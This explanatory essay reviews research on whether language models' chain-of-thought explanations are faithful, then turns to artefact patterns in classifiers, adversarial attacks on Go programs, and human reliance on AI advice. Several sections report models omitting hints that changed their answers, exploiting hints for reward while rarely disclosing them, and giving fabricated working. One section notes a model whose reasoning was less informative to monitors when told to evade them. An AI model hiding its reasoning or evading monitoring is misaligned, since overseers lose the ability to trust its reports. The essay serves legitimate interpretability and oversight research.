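The basic test is to change a detail that should not affect the answer to a question, then check whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions that detail. If the answer changes but the explanation gives only other reasons, the explanation has left out part of what produced the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023. In some prompts they suggested an answer. In others they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. Both changes shifted the models' answers, but neither appeared in the written working. A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains the logic of the experiment. The working stays roughly constant while the answer varies with a feature of the prompt that never appears in the working, so the answer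 must depend on something besides what the working contains.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test, using six kinds of hint, to reasoning models, which developers train to write long working before they answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The working that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

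Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option chosen at random. If a model switched to that option, Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the working depended on the hint. A second method searched the working for keywords such as "professor" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three other models judged the unclear cases.

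| Hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, judged by Claude | Acknowledged, judged by keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
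| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

As judged by Claude, individual models' disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1's rate was about 75%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests this was because his hints were more explicit, his criterion was broader and the model may have changed since then. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact hint and judge.

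The professor's row shows how much the results depend on the judge. The second method counted almost all the working as acknowledging the professor, but Claude often thought that the working did not rely on the professor's opinion. A model can note that an expert favours option C and then argue for C on other grounds. Someone reading this would know about the hint, but not that it had determined the model's answer.

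Some switches may also have happened by chance, since Young compared a single run without the hint to a single run with it. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, changed 186 of 5,976 answers, so chance probably explains few of the switches for the stronger hints. It could explain a larger share for the remark about an earlier conversation, which changed only 650 answers.

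A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' written reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are short. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

### Cutting and corrupting the working

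Hint tests look for influences that the working omits. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model uses what its working contains. In one test, they cut the working off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there.

In one of the researchers' questions, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written working, the model continued to 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was still available and slightly closer to 6%. The mistake changed its answer, so the model was using its working.

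Writing out its reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. This suggests that the model had usually settled on an answer to the science questions before writing anything.

Part of that difference may be due to how easy the questions were. On the easiest set, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without working, so its two answers could differ on at most 8% of the questions, however faithful the working was. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examines the measure with such problems in mind.

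Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a model might reason without showing it. They replaced the written working with rows of dots, and accuracy was no better than with no working at all, so the extra computing time alone did not explain why working helps. They also had another model reword the working, which should have destroyed any code hidden in the original wording, and accuracy stayed about the same. Both results are reassuring, but they come from a 2023 model that wrote about four sentences per question.

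Less reassuringly, they found that on seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing out its reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. The larger model could do more without written reasoning, so it had less need to use it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues measured the effect of individual reasoning steps in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). They stopped a small model after each step, had it finish the problem 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two steps look equally important. The first made no difference to the chance of reaching the original answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94% because it uncovered a sign error.

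Only about 2% of the steps in their main test changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Language models did badly at picking out these steps from the text. Extra training helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but when it was right, even the trained models reached only about 10–20% of the best score the data allowed. Du and colleagues did not test human readers, who might do better, but it would be unwise to assume they would.

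A step with no measured effect may still be part of the argument. The measure identifies steps that change the odds of a particular answer, and a sound calculation may not have any. For example, if a model would always have worked out the next subtotal correctly, writing it down doesn't change the odds, even though the answer depends on that subtotal.

### Adding 36 and 59

A hint test can show that an explanation leaves something out, but it doesn't reveal the rest of the calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) could compare an explanation with the calculation behind it. They built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of parts that are easier to interpret, traced which parts contributed to an answer, and tested the result by altering the corresponding activity in the original model.

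"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimated the total as near 92 by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other found the exact last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

This method is unusual, but it is sound if the rough total is less than 5 away from the true one. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the one nearest the rough total must then be the correct answer. Here the rough total is 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85.

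When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two calculations as before. The model's explanation is a good justifying reason, because it proves that the sum is 95, but it was not the operative reason.

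Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. If so, the model resembles the shoppers who gave plausible reasons for choosing a pair of stockings. This account also suggests that models will often give familiar explanations for alien methods, because human writing contains hardly any descriptions of such methods to imitate.

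The mismatch is harmless here because anyone can check the sum. In another example, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the prompt included a person's suggestion that the final answer was 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but it had got that figure by dividing 4 by 5. The correct cosine is about 0.76. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working consistently arrived at the new suggestion. They tried the same thing with the square root of 64, which the model could work out for itself, and it reached 8 every time.

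The evidence for these accounts is good but selective. In one check, the researchers found the model using the "6 plus 9" pattern in an academic citation, where it added a journal's volume number to its founding date to predict the year. When they replaced the pattern with "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. But they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from those. Other models may also add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and combine them with a method like the angle method Nanda and colleagues discovered.

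### Whether an omission makes an explanation false

Some researchers think hint tests lead people to label explanations unfaithful too readily. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses an instruction that distinguishes between writing something that doesn't represent the model's reasoning, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1, and leaving out something that mattered. Hint tests detect only the second failure. If a doctor cites a clouded lung but forgets to mention the patient's cough, the explanation is incomplete but not false.

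*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tested whether models that leave a hint out of their written reasoning mention it in other attempts at the same question. If a model sometimes mentions the hint, its omissions may just reflect what it happened to include. When the hint was attributed to a professor, one model's mention rate rose to nearly 90% across 16 attempts, while two other models stayed below 50%. For two other kinds of hint, further attempts made little difference.

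Some of the omissions are probably ordinary incompleteness, but that is a weak defence when someone needs to validate a decision. These experiments are designed so that the missing detail is the one that changed the answer. A doctor's note would be seriously misleading if it left out the only finding that separated one diagnosis from another, even if every sentence in it was true.

A hint may also affect the answer by influencing the reasoning the model writes. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint introduces a slight bias that builds up as the model writes, mostly without being mentioned. Each sentence would then help produce the answer, but the hint would have influenced which sentences the model wrote. The paper proposes restarting the model from different points in its reasoning to find where the hint takes effect.

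### When a model needs to write things down

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that developers can monitor a model without a complete record of its reasoning, as long as they have enough information to notice a problem. METR compares the written reasoning to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that need memory or planning. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to carry out a long plan that way.

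Hint tests may understate how informative a model's written reasoning is on tasks it can't do without that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that the model depended on its written reasoning most in algebra, where it did poorly without it. Du and colleagues found that responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that changed the likely outcome, while many responses to easy problems contained none. In their separate test on moral judgements, adding a cue that suggested an answer reduced the share of responses with such a step from 58% to 15%, probably because the cue had often settled the answer before the written reasoning began.

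This protection weakens if models come to need the text less, or learn to control what they put in it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, the new model's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than its predecessor's. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also found that the model broke safety restrictions less often overall. Still, OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. In 2025, some of its researchers had co-written a paper that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

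### Whether the text is reasoning at all

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, think that asking whether a model's working is faithful already assumes too much. In their view, training rewards a model for right answers, and the text before the answer is whatever happened to help produce them. It resembles human working because the model learned from human writing. They see no reason to infer a sudden realisation when DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha".

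Their best evidence comes from mazes. Their group trained transformers to find paths using records from A*, a standard search algorithm, so that a program could check every step of the working. The validity of the working was only loosely related to whether the path was right. They then trained other models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. These models found paths about as well as those trained on the correct records, and sometimes better. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records.

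The experiment shows that a model can benefit from working whose content is irrelevant to the problem, but not that models never use the content. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20%, the later steps and the answer changed too, which would be hard to explain if the calculation didn't depend on the numbers. A model trained only on mazes may also learn different habits from one trained on a large share of everything people have written.

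Kambhampati and colleagues' claim is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that researchers may discover how the text helps a model, and that people may sometimes be able to follow it, but they deny that users can rely on this. In their studies, DeepSeek-R1's long working was the most useful for training other models, but people rated it the least interpretable. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) makes a similar argument about safety and advises against depending on the text in critical settings until there is better evidence that it corresponds to the model's internal computations.

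One proposal is to have people verify the answer instead of the stated reasons. But with a diagnosis or a parole decision, people want to read the reasons largely because they have no other way to check the answer.

### What a faithfulness test cannot establish

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three requirements for faithful working: it must determine the answer, capture everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and change the answer when it is changed. No test described here covers all three. For example, a model could mention every hint and still ignore its own working, or it could closely follow working that a hint had slanted.

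*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes another test, which changes the factors that the stated reasoning named as decisive and checks whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implied. If the stated reason for refusing a loan is the applicant's income, a higher income should change the result. This test would expose some invented reasons, but not the explanation that the model carried the 1, because carrying gives the right answer to every sum and the model's actual method gives the same answer whenever its rough estimate is close enough.

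Lanham and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation. They had no independent way to find out how the model really reached its answers, so they could rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness but not kinds they hadn't thought of. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tries to narrow this gap by corrupting individual reasoning steps and examining the model's internal states. As with the addition example, the conclusions depend on how well researchers can interpret those states.

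This limitation is worse when the model's reasons differ from human ones. To plant a hint, a researcher has to know in advance what might influence the model, so they can't plant a pattern that no one has noticed. The model may also lack words for such a pattern, in which case its written reasoning would have to omit it or describe something else.

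## Whether an unfamiliar pattern is a discovery or an artefact

If researchers find a pattern that nobody had noticed, they still have to work out whether it is a good reason for the decision. It may be a discovery, meaning a regularity in the world, or an artefact of how people collected the data or how the system processes them.

According to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), people can judge a system's reason when they know what the decision should rest on, and when they don't know, they may learn something from the system if they can trust it. For example, one group identified which short stretches of sequence had decided the answers of a classifier that finds splice sites in genes, which could help biologists decide where to look next. But people usually trust a system because of its record, which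 can be very good even when it is produced by an artefact.

### A horse and a copyright mark

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier on a standard public collection of photographs. The two classifiers recognised horses almost equally well, scoring 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100.

Heatmaps suggested that the two classifiers recognised horses in different ways. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright mark at the bottom, often in that corner. When the researchers erased the mark from one of these photographs, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the mark to a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Erasing the mark made almost no difference to the network.

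This kind of error is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. The copyright marks had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, even though researchers used the collection to measure progress.

The older classifier also recognised boats by the water beneath them, and it misclassified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Water is a better reason than a copyright mark because boats are usually on water. But it is a poor reason when a boat is in dry dock, so a pattern can be true of the world and still fail when conditions change.

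The neural network also had a fault, which was that it used padding at the edges of pictures to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had added the padding to make the pictures square, by repeating the pixels at their borders, and the network probably relied on it because in aeroplane pictures it usually continued a plain blue sky. They missed this when they looked through heatmaps by hand, but found it with a program that groups similar heatmaps, so that a person can examine a few typical patterns instead of thousands of images. A person still has to judge each group, which is easy when it shows padding but would be much harder if it showed a patch of diaphragm.

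### Why the record looks the same

Suppose a hospital tests a network on X-rays from 1,000 people with a disease and 1,000 without it. A mark that has nothing to do with the disease appears on 95% of the first group's images and 5% of the second's. If the network classifies the marked images as positive and the rest as negative, it gets 950 right in each group, an accuracy of 95%.

Now suppose the network relies on a real but unknown sign of the disease, which also appears in 95% of the first group and 5% of the second. The network's accuracy would again be 95%. More test cases from the same hospital would not show which of the two patterns the network had found.

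A second hospital might separate them. If the mark appears on 30% of the images in both groups there, the network gets 300 of the first group and 700 of the second right, so its accuracy falls to 50%. It would fall to 50% whatever the share, as long as the share was the same in both groups. But the result at a second hospital can also mislead:

| What the network relies on | First hospital | Second hospital |
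| --- | --- | --- |
| A mark that is equally common in both groups at the second hospital | 95% | 50% |
| A mark that the second hospital uses in the same way as the first | 95% | 95% |
| A real sign of the disease | 95% | 95% |
| A real sign that 60% of the second hospital's other patients also have, because of a different illness | 95% | 67.5% |

A fall in accuracy is a warning that the pattern may be an artefact, but neither a fall nor a steady score proves whether it is an artefact or a discovery.

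*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects this problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two statements disagree only about emeralds after that date.

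The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped people to notice properties, such as green, that had helped their ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust familiar patterns. But as Buckner points out, it doesn't show that unfamiliar ones are useless, and there is no reason evolution would have prepared people for problems such as predicting how proteins fold.

### Asthma and pneumonia

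A pattern can be accurate at every hospital and still be a bad reason for a decision. In the best-known example, a project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a system that produced readable rules, trained on the same kind of data, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk.

According to Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, doctors considered pneumonia patients with asthma to be at very high risk, so they treated these patients aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The treatment brought their risk of death below that of the general population.

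Suppose, using invented figures, that 12% of patients with asthma would die under ordinary care but only 5% die with the intensive care they receive, and that 8% of other patients die. A model that predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma is then correct, as it would be at any other hospital that treats them the same way. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit and sent these patients home, it would withdraw the care that made the prediction correct, and their death rate could rise from 5% to 12% or more.

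The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky for real patients and used a simpler statistical model. Caruana thinks the networks had probably learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers could have corrected that pattern, but they had found it only because the other system's rules were readable, and they could not tell what else the networks had learned.

### Reading race from medical images

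People could explain the asthma pattern as soon as they saw it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reported one that is harder to explain. Networks could identify patients' race from X-rays, using cues that people could not find.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar test on ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted patients' age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The paper's experiments suggest that the networks predicted race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data.

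Existing medical knowledge supports this reading. Hearts change with age and differ between the sexes in ways visible on ultrasound, while the usual measurements hardly vary by race. So the age and sex predictions are probably based on anatomy, even though doctors don't normally use these videos to estimate a patient's age. This doesn't settle what the X-ray networks detected, because an X-ray shows different parts of the body.

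Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) reported in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, without images. The pattern could come from differences in health, in care or in how well the instruments work for different patients, and accurate prediction doesn't distinguish between these. The source matters for diagnosis because a network that can detect race might use it as a shortcut, and a doctor looking at a medical image would not be able to tell that it had.

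### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The most direct evidence that networks use patterns people can't see comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a system give a wrong answer. In one case, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made a network classify it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers assumed that such errors came from random quirks in the training data.

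*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed a different explanation. It defines a feature as any rule that turns an image into a number. Suppose the label *y* is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature *f* is useful if *y* × *f* is positive on average, so it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each image.

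For example, a feature might have a value of 0.5 for every cat and −0.5 for every dog, so the average of *y* × *f* is 0.5. If an invisible change to an image can shift the value by 0.8 in either direction, an adversary can bring the average down to −0.3. The feature is useful on ordinary images but not robust. Training for accuracy alone does not penalize a network for using it.

To test whether real photographs contain features like this, Ilyas and colleagues altered a set of training images. For example, they might take a picture of a dog, change it imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat". To a person, the new collection looked like mislabelled photographs.

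They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and with part of ImageNet, a larger collection.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
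| Altered images, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among ten equally common classes would give 10% accuracy. With random labels, a little of the networks' accuracy could have come from the visible content, because the alterations might have made it match the new label very slightly. The fixed rule removes this possibility, because if every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call ordinary dogs cats and be wrong. These networks still classified 43.7% of the ordinary images correctly, so they must have learned a lot from the invisible changes.

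According to Buckner, several research groups examined these results, and even the initial sceptics replicated and extended them. The experiment is good evidence that the invisible features are more than accidents of a particular training sample. But the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. A faint copyright mark common on pictures of cats would have produced the same result, so the experiment doesn't show that the features belong to cats rather than to the collection.

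Some adversarial examples do not depend on a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs". A small change that fools a network therefore does not necessarily reveal a predictive pattern.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on features people can't perceive, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They think developers who want such explanations would have to build human preferences into training, which would mean giving up some features that predict well.

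### Artefacts that carry information

Buckner thinks artefacts are a third category of pattern, distinct from signal and noise, because they can be useful for prediction without being features of the thing under study. He argues that researchers too often treat every pattern as either signal or noise.

One of his examples is a lens flare, the streak of light that can appear when a camera points towards the sun. A viewer can tell from the flare where the sun is and how bright it is. But the streak was not in the scene, and its shape depends partly on the lens.

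Another example comes from signal processing, where engineers often approximate a signal by adding together smooth waves. If the signal jumps suddenly from 0 to 1, the sum of the waves rises to about 1.09 just after the jump before it settles. Adding more waves moves this peak closer to the jump but does not get rid of it. Whether the peak is a good reason depends on what an engineer concludes from it. It shows roughly where the jump is, but the signal itself never reaches 1.09.

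Buckner thinks we shouldn't dismiss a pattern just because people can't perceive it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see vivid contrasts in feathers that look dull to us. Those contrasts may be essential for explaining how the birds choose mates. A network could similarly detect something real that human senses miss.

Buckner uses protein folding to show why the question matters. In its first competition, DeepMind's program AlphaFold beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Other work suggested that networks might make such predictions from complicated patterns spread along the whole protein. Buckner speculates that these patterns resemble the invisible features in photographs. If they do, biologists could gain a great deal by using them, but would risk building theories on an artefact similar to a lens flare.

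### Go programs and a ring of stones

An artefact can survive in a system that is far better at its task than any person. KataGo, the Go program that researchers used to score professional players' moves, learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program could query KataGo's network while planning its moves, but it had to follow the ordinary rules of the game.

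A program trained to beat the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although its training took less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. Even amateurs can beat this program. It wins by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring, which KataGo fails to protect in time. KataGo still lost 72% of its games when it searched ten million positions before each move. Human experts have learned the trick and can use it without a computer's help against several superhuman programs.

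Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- **More examples.** KataGo's developer had added positions with rings to its training. The updated program defended well against the original attack, but a new version of the attack won 56% of games against it, even when KataGo searched very deeply (65,536 steps per move).
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training against new attackers. A fresh attacker then beat it in 81% of games at a lower but still superhuman setting, after using less than 5% as much computing power as the defender.
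- **A different design.** They trained a Go program with another type of network, in case the original type was to blame. It also lost to ring attacks.

The successful attacks used rings of slightly different shapes and sizes. People find all of them about equally easy to defend against, and can quickly teach a beginner how. The programs seem to have learned about particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because the programs played only against themselves, and playing an opponent with the same blind spot does little to correct it.

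The researchers also found a completely different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. An attacker that exploited it won 91% of games against a late-2023 version of KataGo. Repairing a known artefact therefore gives little evidence about undiscovered ones.

KataGo is still much stronger than people in ordinary games, and many of its unfamiliar moves are probably good. But its record in those games did not reveal the ring problem. The people who discovered it were looking for positions in which the program would fail.

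### Other sites, other methods and the data themselves

The simplest test is to try the system at a new site, which was informative in the case of the heart videos. The test works best when the new site differs from the old one in ways that might have produced an artefact. Even then, two hospitals may share irrelevant cues, as DeGrave and colleagues found.

Buckner suggests training several different kinds of model on the same data and checking whether the same pattern appears in each, a comparison much like robustness analysis, which he borrows from sociology. If the pattern appears in all of them, it is less likely to come from one model's way of processing images, as the aeroplane padding did. Researchers would also have to vary the source of the data to rule out a shortcut that all the models share.

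They can also look for artefacts before training anything. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut in COVID-19 X-ray collections. For example, if a network that responds only to sharpness can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the collection contains a sharpness shortcut. The paper found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. This method can't rule out kinds of shortcut that nobody thought to look for.

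*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, describes software that checks large collections of X-rays and suggests images for a person to review. A review a year into the pandemic found no COVID-19 imaging models ready for clinical use. According to the paper, shortcuts were a major reason for this, and adding more data doesn't necessarily help.

### Changing the input and changing the world

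Erasing the copyright mark from the classifier's input showed that the classifier had relied on the mark. People could immediately reject the mark as a reason because they know what a horse is.

To find out whether an unfamiliar pattern supports a decision, someone usually has to study or change the world outside the system. Buckner gives the example of visual migraines he got when he lived in Germany and cycled through one particular forest on sunny days, probably because of the flickering light. He had these migraines nowhere else in the country, so they predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, but preventing them with medicine would not have changed the trees.

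The asthma case needs both kinds of intervention. Changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in a patient's record would show whether a model used the diagnosis. To learn how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma who receive only ordinary care, doctors would have to withhold intensive care from some of them. Caruana points out that collecting that data would be unethical. Doctors could reject the pattern without the experiment because they already understood how treatment had produced it.

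### Test cases for a rule that people know

When people know the rule a system should have learned, they can write test cases for each part of it. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) did this for legal decisions in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*. One of their examples is an invented welfare benefit for people who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions, including being of pension age and living within a certain distance of the hospital (or beyond that distance, if the patient does not stay overnight).

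The researchers generated thousands of applications and trained small networks to decide them. They then built one test in which only the age condition could fail and another in which only the distance condition could. These are the results for their simplest network:

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Age test | Distance test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 cases, rejected applicants fail one or more conditions | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
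| 50,000 cases of the same kind | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases, rejected applicants fail exactly one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The first network was right 99% of the time on ordinary cases but did little better than a coin toss on the special ones. Rejected applicants in the ordinary cases failed about four conditions on average, so a network could ignore two of the six and still be right about 99% of the time. More training data of the same kind helped only a little. Training on applicants who failed a single condition almost solved the problem, because the network could no longer get those cases right without learning every condition.

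Steging and colleagues repeated the exercise with the Dutch law on compensation for damage. Under this law, someone has to pay only if several conditions hold, including that the act can be imputed to them. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98–99% on ordinary tests. The paper reports that when the act could not be imputed to the person, one of these networks wrongly required payment 87.5% of the time. That is somewhat higher than the networks' overall accuracy of 91–94% on the same test implies, which is an error rate of between about a half and three-quarters in such cases. Even at the lower rates, the networks had largely ignored a condition that could decide a case.

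This method takes few resources, doesn't require access to a network's inner workings, and led directly to a repair. But it depends on an expert who can write down the right answer for each test case, so it suits the first of the two situations that Lapuschkin and colleagues describe. When a system uses an unfamiliar pattern, such tests can show that it fails to account for something people know to be important, but not whether the pattern it uses instead is any good.

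### Independent experiments

If no rule is available, the best evidence comes from an experiment whose result does not depend on the system. Buckner suggests that biologists could use a pattern that a network has found in proteins to make a protein fold in a particular way. If this worked, the pattern would probably be more than an artefact, even if nobody could describe it. He accepts that this standard may be too strict for some sciences, which can only show that a pattern holds in many different conditions.

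Doctors could investigate the diaphragm in a similar way. They might X-ray each patient before, during and after an infection, using the same machine and the same position every time. A separate laboratory test would establish when each patient was infected. If the network's response to the diaphragm rose with the infection and fell with recovery, neither the hospital nor the patient's usual posture could explain the change. If the response stayed the same, the pattern would be no use for detecting the disease, even if it had often given the right answer before.

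## Whether explanations help people trust the right decisions

A doctor who has to act on a flag today can't wait for months of X-ray experiments, but a system can explain its flag immediately. Many developers hope such explanations will help people decide when to follow the system's advice. To do that, an explanation has to make the doctor more likely to accept a correct flag and more likely to reject a wrong one. In several of the main experiments, explanations made little difference or led people to accept more of both the correct and the incorrect advice.

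### Measuring reliance

Suppose an AI advises a person on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80 of them. The person accepts 80% of its right advice and 80% of its wrong advice. That gives 64 right decisions from accepting right advice and 4 from rejecting wrong advice, a total of 68. Suppose explanations then raise both rates to 90%. The total rises to 72 + 2 = 74, but the person is no better at telling right advice from wrong. Accepting all the advice would have given 80 right decisions.

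More generally, someone who accepts a fraction *a* of the right advice and a fraction *b* of the wrong advice makes 80*a* + 20(1 − *b*) right decisions:

| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right decisions out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 68 |
| 90% | 90% | 74 |
| 100% | 100% | 80 |
| 90% | 50% | 82 |
| 70% | 30% | 70 |

To be more accurate than the AI, a person has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose the AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Someone who accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones rejects 8 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and so is more accurate than the AI. Someone who accepts 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones is also much more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, but rejects 24 right answers and only 14 wrong ones, and would do better by accepting everything. An experiment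 therefore needs to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers as well as accuracy.

Agreement can also mislead, because a person who agrees with the advice may have reached the same answer alone. Researchers can check this by asking for an answer before they show the advice. For numerical estimates, they often report the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If someone first values an apartment at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, they have moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

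### Reviews, law questions and apartments

Many early studies found that explanations made people more accurate, but in those studies the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the best policy in such cases would have been to let the AI decide alone.

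Researchers designed experiments in which the AI and the people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Some participants saw only its answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of highlighted words, and for the law questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had prepared.

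On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding highlighted words to explain the answer gave 88%, and explanations made no significant improvement on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

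The book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved accuracy there when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less.

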